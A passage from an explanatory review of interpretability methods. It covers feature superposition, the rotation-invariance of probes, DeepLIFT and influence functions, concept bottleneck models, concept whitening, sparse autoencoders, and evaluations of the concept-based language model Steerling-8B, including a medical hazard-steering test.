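| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| *A* | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *A* and *B* | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

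When one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, and the ReLU removes it. When all three are active, they cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no later layer or probe can distinguish the two cases.

Whether this loss of information is worth accepting depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability *p*. A network could give *A* and *B* a unit each and always guess the average value, *p*, for *C*, which would give an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). With the triangle, the average squared error is 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*). If each feature is active in 10% of inputs, the error is 0.09 with separate units and 0.0165 with the triangle. If each is active in half of the inputs, the errors are 0.25 and 0.56. The errors are equal when *p* is one-third.

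When features are rare, the loss therefore rewards overlap rather than merely failing to reward separate features, which makes step 2 of the argument much stronger. In the experiments, a network with two units and five features of differing importance stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

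Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Their networks had to reconstruct every feature, while a classifier can discard features that don't help predict the label. The amount of overlap also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay is a good way to change it in similar small networks.

Overlap also affects what single units respond to. If one of the two units points along *A*'s direction, it responds positively only to *A*. If the whole triangle is then turned so that the unit points halfway between *A* and *B*, 60 degrees from each, the unit responds to both with a strength of 0.5. It is now polysemantic, although the three features are as far apart as before.

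### Rotating a layer and undoing the rotation

A rotation like this one can show which of the four methods depend on how features line up with units. As in the AlexNet experiment, a rotation *Q* replaces a hidden layer's activations *h*, after the activation function, with *Qh*. Changing the next layer's weights from *V* to *VQᵀ* undoes the rotation, so every output of the network stays the same. If a method explains the original and rotated networks differently, its explanations depend on something that doesn't affect the outputs.

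If a linear probe on the original layer computes *Wh* + *b*, a probe on the rotated layer *Qh* with weights *WQᵀ* and the same bias computes the same scores. Any probe on the rotated layer can be converted back in the same way, so the best probes for the two layers have equal loss and equal accuracy. This still holds if the fitting penalizes the sum of the squared weights, because rotation doesn't change that sum. It can fail for probes that use only some of a layer's units, like the ones Alain and Bengio fitted to random samples of activations in Inception v3.

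**DeepLIFT.** Under the Linear rule, a linear layer's multipliers are its weights. The chain rule multiplies the rotation's weights, *Q*, by the new next layer's weights, *VQᵀ*, which gives *VQᵀQ* = *V*, as before. Every ReLU receives the same input as before in both the reference run and the real one, so the Rescale rule's multipliers don't change either. The attribution scores of the pixels or DNA letters therefore stay the same.

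The RevealCancel rule doesn't have this property, because it separates the positive contributions to a unit from the negative ones, and a rotation can change which contributions are positive. In the network that computes min(5, 3), the rule originally gives each input a score of 1.5. If the network first rotates the two inputs by 45 degrees and then undoes the rotation in the weights that follow, the ReLU receives a single positive contribution of 2 instead of 5 and −3. Nothing is left to cancel, so the scores become 0 and 3, the same misleading result that the Rescale rule gives. The Shapley values are still 1.5 each, because they depend only on the function a network computes.

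**Influence functions.** Replacing *V* with *VQᵀ* rotates the list of parameters by some larger rotation, *P*. Each gradient *g* becomes *Pg*, and the Hessian becomes *PHPᵀ*. The influence score is then

−(*Pg*_test)ᵀ(*PHPᵀ*)⁻¹(*Pg*) = −*g*_testᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

which is the original score. Damping doesn't affect this result, because it adds the same constant in every direction.

The two-pixel example shows the same thing numerically. The training image is (0.3, 0.9), and the Hessian has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. For the test image (1, 0), the product of the test image, the inverse Hessian and the training image is −0.1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the training image becomes (0.85, 0.42), the test image becomes (0.71, −0.71), and the Hessian has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The product is still −0.1. Some shortcuts lose this property. For example, keeping only the Hessian's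 diagonal to save computation would give 0.15 before the rotation and −0.1 after it.

Network Dissection labels each unit separately, so rotating the representation can change the labels completely. When Bau and colleagues did this in AlexNet, they lost most of the detected concepts.

| Method | Effect of rotating the layer and undoing it |
|---|---|
| Best linear probe on all the units | Same accuracy |
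| Network Dissection | Different labels, usually fewer |
| DeepLIFT, Linear and Rescale rules | Same scores |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | Scores can change |
| Influence functions with the full Hessian | Same scores |

The complaint that concepts don't line up with units therefore counts against Network Dissection but barely affects the other three methods. Network Dissection's dependence on units is also useful, because in many networks the units are special directions, and only a method that depends on the units could have discovered this.

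### Overlap that remains in any set of units

A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so a method can pass this test and still have trouble with overlapping features. The criticism can therefore be restated without mentioning units.

Reading or changing one feature with a probe also involves others. In the triangle, adding 1 along *A*'s direction lowers the readings for *B* and *C* by 0.5 each. If a researcher instead erases *A*'s direction, the reading for *B* when only *B* is active falls from 1 to 0.75. Any change in the network's output could then come from the damage to *B*.

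With five features in a pentagon, overlap can also cause false alarms. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If both of *A*'s neighbours are active and *A* is absent, the reading for *A* is 0.62. If *A* is active along with one of the two features furthest from it, the reading is 0.19. A different linear probe can't fix this. The midpoint between the activations for *A* with one distant feature and *A* with the other is also on the line between the activations for an empty input and for *A*'s two neighbours. A linear probe that classified *A* as present in the first pair of inputs and absent in the second would have to classify that point both ways.

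Sharkey and colleagues raise the related problem that probes detect correlations. They recommend using probes only to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions. But correlations can mislead a probe even if the network represents its features separately, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of gender and profession. Training networks to have separate features would therefore not remove this problem, though better-chosen examples might.

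DeepLIFT shows where in the input the evidence lies, but not which feature of that part mattered. Suppose a patch of snow raises one feature, *a*, by 3 and another, *b*, by 2, and the output is *a* − *b*. The patch gets a score of 3 − 2 = 1. The score would be the same even if the network kept *a* and *b* perfectly separate, because the chain rule adds up the contributions along all the paths from the patch to the output.

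Separate features would let a researcher break the score down. If *a* and *b* each have their own unit, the researcher can report contributions of 3 and −2 through the two units, and then find out what each unit responds to. After a 45-degree rotation, one unit holds (*a* + *b*)/√2 and the other (*b* − *a*)/√2, and the contributions through them are 0 and 1. These still add up to 1, but they no longer show that the patch had two opposite effects.

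Influence scores have the same limitation. In the last layer of a two-class classifier, the gradient for an example is proportional to its activations. If the Hessian is the same in all directions, the influence of one photograph on another is therefore proportional to the sum of the products of their activations. Suppose a training photograph has activations of 2 for snow and 1 for fur, measured from their averages, and a test photograph has 2 and −1. The products are 4 and −1, which total 3. If snow and fur have separate units, we can say that snow increased the training photograph's influence and fur reduced it. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the products to 1.5 and 1.5, which still total 3 but no longer show the separate effects of snow and fur.

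Both methods produce a single number because of how they work, not because the features are entangled. But entanglement removes the most obvious way to divide that number among the features.

### How readable overlapping features are

Step 4 of the argument, that post-hoc methods can only describe mixtures, is too strong if features are rare. In the triangle, a probe that outputs "yes" whenever the reading for *A* is above 0.25 is right for seven of the eight combinations of features and wrong only when all three are active. If each feature is active in 10% of inputs, that happens once in a thousand inputs, so the probe is 99.9% accurate. Always outputting "no" would be 90% accurate. If each feature is active half of the time, the probe's accuracy falls to 87.5%.

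In larger layers, interference depends on how many features are active at once. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. If ten other features are active, each with the value 1, their interference typically adds up to about 0.14, which is small compared with the signal of 1 from the feature being read. With 100 active features it is about 0.44, and a probe that reads along the feature's own direction would make frequent mistakes.

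Features that often occur together are the most likely to interfere, but the small networks of Elhage and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. When two sets of ten features shared ten units, and the features within each set always appeared together, the network stored each set's features at right angles to one another. The overlap was between the sets, which were rarely active at the same time. If real networks do this too, a researcher who studies only one type of input may find its features nearly separate.

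Researchers can also look for overlapping directions after training, using sparse autoencoders with more features than the layer has units. These are themselves a post-hoc method, so to the extent that they work, overlap doesn't defeat post-hoc explanation in general. But their reconstructions are still far from exact. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The features that an autoencoder finds also depend on the texts used to fit it. Sharkey and colleagues also consider it unclear whether superposition correctly describes what networks do or is merely a useful way to think about them.

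### When a mixture is the right answer

An explanation that reports a mixture of features may be accurate. Suppose a network has learned a single direction for "wolf in snow" because every wolf in its training data stood in snow. Listing "wolf" and "snow" as two features would be tidier but unfaithful, because the network cannot respond to one without the other. A researcher who learns that the two are mixed can predict that the network will do badly with wolves on grass.

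In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, when two features, *a* and *b*, always appeared together and the network had too little room for both, it stored (*a* + *b*)/√2 and discarded the difference between them. The network then has one feature, which people may have no name for, and calling that feature entangled compares the network with concepts it never learned.

Similarly, if a unit responds to both horses and dogs, that is a finding about the network. The criticism is more serious when a method hides the mixture, as Network Dissection does by giving each unit only one label.

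This reply is also limited, because someone may need to change one feature without affecting another, for example to make a model ignore gender but not profession. An accurate report that the two features share a direction explains why this is difficult but doesn't make it easier.

### Unused features and rival explanations

This criticism often appears alongside another, that a network may not use what a probe finds. Separate features would not answer that objection, because a feature can have a unit to itself and still play no part in the output. They would make it easier to test whether the network uses a feature, since a researcher could switch off one unit without disturbing the rest.

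The other objection is that training could have produced an equally accurate network that worked differently. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a deeper problem than the lack of separate features. They cite studies in which models of nearly equal accuracy produced contradictory explanations for the same input.

This can happen with perfectly separate features. Suppose one unit detects wolf-shaped outlines and another detects snow, and the two always appear together in the data. One network's output copies the outline unit, and another network's output copies the snow unit. Both networks classify every example correctly. If both units are at zero in the reference run, DeepLIFT gives the outline and snow units scores of 1 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and 1 in the second. Each explanation is correct for its own network, and the difference matters for a photo of a wolf without snow, which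 only the first network would classify correctly.

Madsen and colleagues respond by using the same list of concepts, the same reference for a missing input and the same way of dividing up the output for every model their training procedure can produce. That would make explanations easier to compare. But the scores of the two networks in the example would still differ, even if both networks used the same two concepts, "wolf outline" and "snow".

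How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A bank explaining why its model rejected a loan only needs to explain that model. A biologist who uses DeepLIFT to learn which DNA letters control a gene wants to know about the gene, so they should check whether networks trained separately on the same data agree.

Even a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the same task as in the example with horizontal and vertical strokes. The network was small enough to check every possible subset of its units, and many subsets could do the task perfectly by themselves. The researchers also tried two different step-by-step procedures as explanations, and both matched the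 network's internal states perfectly when the researchers intervened on those states. They discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique or only needs to let people predict and control the network.

Some networks also differ only in how they carry out the same procedure, as a network and its rotated copy do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first working out what that explanation is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that could implement one is equivalent to every network that could implement the other. They tried the method on transformers.

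## Training networks so that their features are separate

Ordinary training can mix a network's features together, so researchers have tried to keep them separate by naming units in advance, restricting which units can connect, and building a language model around a list of concepts. They can test any of these methods by changing a named feature and checking whether the output changes as the name suggests. For example, if they switch off "snow" in a wolf classifier, the classifier should stop relying on snow but still recognize wolves by their shape.

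### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a short list of concepts, then makes its final prediction from that list alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the final prediction is the severity of arthritis. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models by giving one layer of an ordinary network one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label.

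They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the first part's predictions. The joint version trains both parts at once on

task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

One task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. For comparison, Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes for the same attributes to an ordinary network trained only to identify species.

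| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with probes | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |

The F1 score for the concepts was 0.77 with probes and 0.92 with a bottleneck. On the x-rays, the bottlenecks also predicted the concepts better than probes did, and they graded the arthritis at least as accurately as an ordinary network.

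This comparison is good evidence for training with concept labels, but a poor measure of entanglement. Training the bottleneck model could adjust the whole network to predict the attributes, while the probes could use only what the finished network had kept. The ordinary network may have discarded some attributes rather than mixed them together.

The bird labels also described species, not individual photographs. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Someone could therefore look up all 112 attributes from the species the ordinary network predicted, and they would all be right whenever the species was right, which was 82.5% of the time. If the wrongly predicted species differed from the true ones in a fifth of their attributes, the concept error would be 3.5%, about the same as the bottleneck's.

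The main advantage of bottlenecks is that people can change the concepts. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten concepts on each x-ray, the typical error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3, fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones didn't always help. In a joint x-ray model with λ set to 0.01, it slightly increased the error, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after well. It also helped less when the second part of the model was linear, even though the model was about as accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

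They also tested a version of the snow problem by pasting each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck relied less on the background, probably because species with different backgrounds shared attributes.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a named unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose two species have identical attributes, including red wings. A jointly trained model can still tell them apart by giving "red wings" a value of 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second. Both values count as "yes", so the concept loss stays low, and the second part of the model can use a cut-off of 0.8 to separate the species. If a person confirms that the wings are red by setting the value to 1, the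 model will always choose the first species.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Someone could calculate exactly how the output responds to this variable and still be misled by its name.

Independent training avoids this problem while the second part is being trained, because that part receives only the true labels. Some of the joint bird model's accuracy may have come from leakage, which may be one reason the independent model made more mistakes.

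### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed concept whitening along with their criticism of post-hoc methods. Concept whitening reserves some of a layer's units for named concepts and leaves the rest free to carry other information. It replaces batch normalization and has two steps.

The first step, whitening, makes the units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. If *x* and *y* each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, then (*x* + *y*)/√6 and (*y* − *x*)/√2 are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Because any rotation preserves both properties, the second step can use one that makes pictures of beds strongly activate one reserved unit and pictures of lamps another.

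Chen, Bei and Rudin reported that training a network to keep its features separate did not harm accuracy. To check whether the network used a concept's unit, they shuffled the unit's values among images and measured how much the loss rose. A rise shows that the network uses the unit, but not that the unit represents only that concept.

Whitening is also a problem for concepts that tend to occur together, because it makes units uncorrelated. Beds and lamps often appear in the same rooms, so a perfect bed detector and a perfect lamp detector would be correlated. With whitening, at least one of the two units must therefore detect its concept imperfectly.

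### Modular and sparse networks

The clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues doesn't name any features. It divides a layer's units into arbitrary groups of equal size before training and rewards the network for keeping its large weights within groups. Training minimizes

cross-entropy − λ*C*

where *C* is the share of the total squared weight that connects units in the same group.

In a CIFAR-10 network with four groups, the groups came to specialize. One could recognize deer with the other three switched off, and the network recognized deer poorly without it. When Golechha and colleagues pruned the connections that each class didn't need, the remaining part was on average 61% larger in an ordinary network than in the modular one. When they fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2, about 30% of the correct predictions they examined relied on all four groups after ordinary training,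 compared with about 1% after modular training. They found no loss of performance from modular training on these small tasks.

Switching off a group therefore has a fairly specific effect, but the groups have no names from which to predict it. The researchers had to work out each group's role afterwards, and the group that recognized ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The loss does not separate the features within a group.

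OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes this idea further by setting nearly all of a language model's weights to zero during training. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the matching quotation mark, the part of the network needed for the task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Researchers could trace some of these computations step by step and check their explanations by removing units. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable ordinary one.

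### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output. Madsen and colleagues describe it in detail.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers made one automatically. They used a language model to tag passages from 6.6 million documents and grouped the tags into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label all the training text. In a pilot study, people rated how well different names fitted the words associated with a concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

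The concept layer splits the final activations, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a sum over the named concepts, each with its own direction and an activation between 0 and 1. The second, *u*, is a similar sum over about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder, *ε*, is what the first two don't explain. The output step is linear, so the score for every possible next token splits into the same three parts. A score of 5 for "Paris" might consist of 3 from named concepts, 1 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

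This split is exact only because the remainder includes whatever the concepts leave out, so one could split any network's activations this way. Changing a concept has an effect only if the remainder keeps its old value, because recalculating the remainder would cancel the change.

How much the concepts explain matters more. Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the output scores. They calculate this from absolute values, which can make the remainder look less important than it is. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed concepts −9 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, even though the remainder is half of the final score of 2.

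In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model performs using only named concepts. They trained small models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model restricted to these concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, meaning it was much worse at predicting the next token. Adding a remainder, which carries information the named concepts don't capture, closed most of the gap.

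Barbiero and colleagues also found that Steerling-8B's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the named concepts. But they left the unnamed concepts out of this calculation, so it can't show how much of the work the named ones do. (The assessment isn't fully independent, because Barbiero gave feedback on the Steerling paper.)

Steerling-8B doesn't eliminate overlapping directions either. Its concept layer stores two lists of numbers for each of more than 33,000 named concepts, and each list is as long as *h*. The layer has about 340 million parameters, 4% of the model's total, so each list has at most about 5,000 numbers. That many concept directions have to overlap in a space of about 5,000 dimensions.

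When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", this suppressed words about publishing but also promoted unrelated ones, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They fixed this by lowering only the scores of tokens that the concept would normally raise.

### What Steerling-8B cost in performance

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion to repair weaknesses in areas such as mathematics and code. The model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2 7B, reached 67.3%. The gap was wider among versions trained to follow instructions, where Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%.

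These models differ in data, design and compute, so comparing them can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the layer, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with compute. But they report no eight-billion-parameter model without the layer, so this finding is unconfirmed at full size.

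The design also doesn't show how much each training example affected an output, which is what influence functions try to estimate. To trace an output to training data, Steerling-8B searches for training passages similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages caused it.

### Changing Steerling-8B's named concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested whether adding a concept's direction made the model write about that concept. They used 72 randomly chosen concepts, and another language model scored the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and on writing quality.

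| Version and method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, concept's direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, concept's direction added | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the direction usually had the named effect, but asking for the concept in the prompt gave much better writing. For less common concepts, the pretrained model often didn't respond. About a third never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers pushed.

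Giving concepts their own directions was not enough to make them a reliable way to control the model. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never encountered such changes in training, so they added short phases to the later training in which they inserted a concept's direction and rewarded the model for responding to it. In a smaller experiment, further training without these phases raised the concept score to 1.21. Adding the phases raised it only to 1.24, but improved the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14.

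### Untangling features after training

Sparse autoencoders try to separate features without retraining the network. An autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, *h*, as a list of feature values, *z*, usually longer than *h* and with no negative entries. It then tries to restore *h* as a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training minimizes

‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*

where *h*′ is the restored version. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes using many features at once.

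The triangle of three features in two units shows why the penalty helps. The three directions add up to zero, so the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce identical activations. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which has only one active feature. This works if the network's features are rarely active.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used the method to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set that feature to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature clearly had the expected effect, although we can infer little about its role in ordinary text from such an extreme setting.

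Sparse autoencoders have done less well in broader tests. Prompting and other simple methods beat them in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards chosen concepts. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random components matched fully trained ones when researchers predicted labels from a few features and when they edited features to change the output. Madsen and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features.

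A random baseline can do well on these tests because a long list of random directions will contain some that happen to correlate with almost any label. A good score therefore isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses, though the trained features may still be meaningful.

Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts may have a similar problem. They are trained along with the rest of the model, but no labels define their meanings in advance.

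### A medical test of both approaches

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested built-in concepts and post-hoc methods on the same task. (This is not the Basu group that studied influence functions.) Language models had to identify which of 400 short patient cases needed urgent action. The researchers then tried to correct missed hazards by changing the models' activations.

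In one study, researchers changed 20 concepts at a time in Steerling-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, they either changed 20 features from a sparse autoencoder or added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards. The Steerling-8B figures cover only the cases a doctor wrote for the study.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
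| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to high observed values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: average difference, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: average difference, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

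Switching hazard concepts off in Steerling-8B had a similar effect to switching them on, and random concepts did no worse. If the concept names were reliable, the model should have missed more hazards with the hazard concepts off and fewer with them on.

However, much of this may be chance. Basu and colleagues report that over 99.9% of the concept activations were already below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero should usually have changed very little, yet 42 of the 132 answers changed. The original answers involved random sampling, and Steerling-8B had detected 36% of these hazards. If every case had the same 36% chance of detection, running the model again would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Basu and colleagues also set concept activations directly, whereas Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction in earlier layers, so adding the direction might still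 work.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence too. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text from the 400 cases, and its features were hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 of the 16,384 active at each token.

The simplest post-hoc method, the average difference, gave the best result. At strength 10, it corrected 19 missed hazards and lost only four correct detections, but left three-quarters of the recorded misses uncorrected. There was no random control at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction did more harm than good, while the average difference still helped. Some of the recorded misses weren't real, because the automatic scoring overlooked advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Better scoring raised Qwen's measured detection rate before any changes from 45% to 73%.
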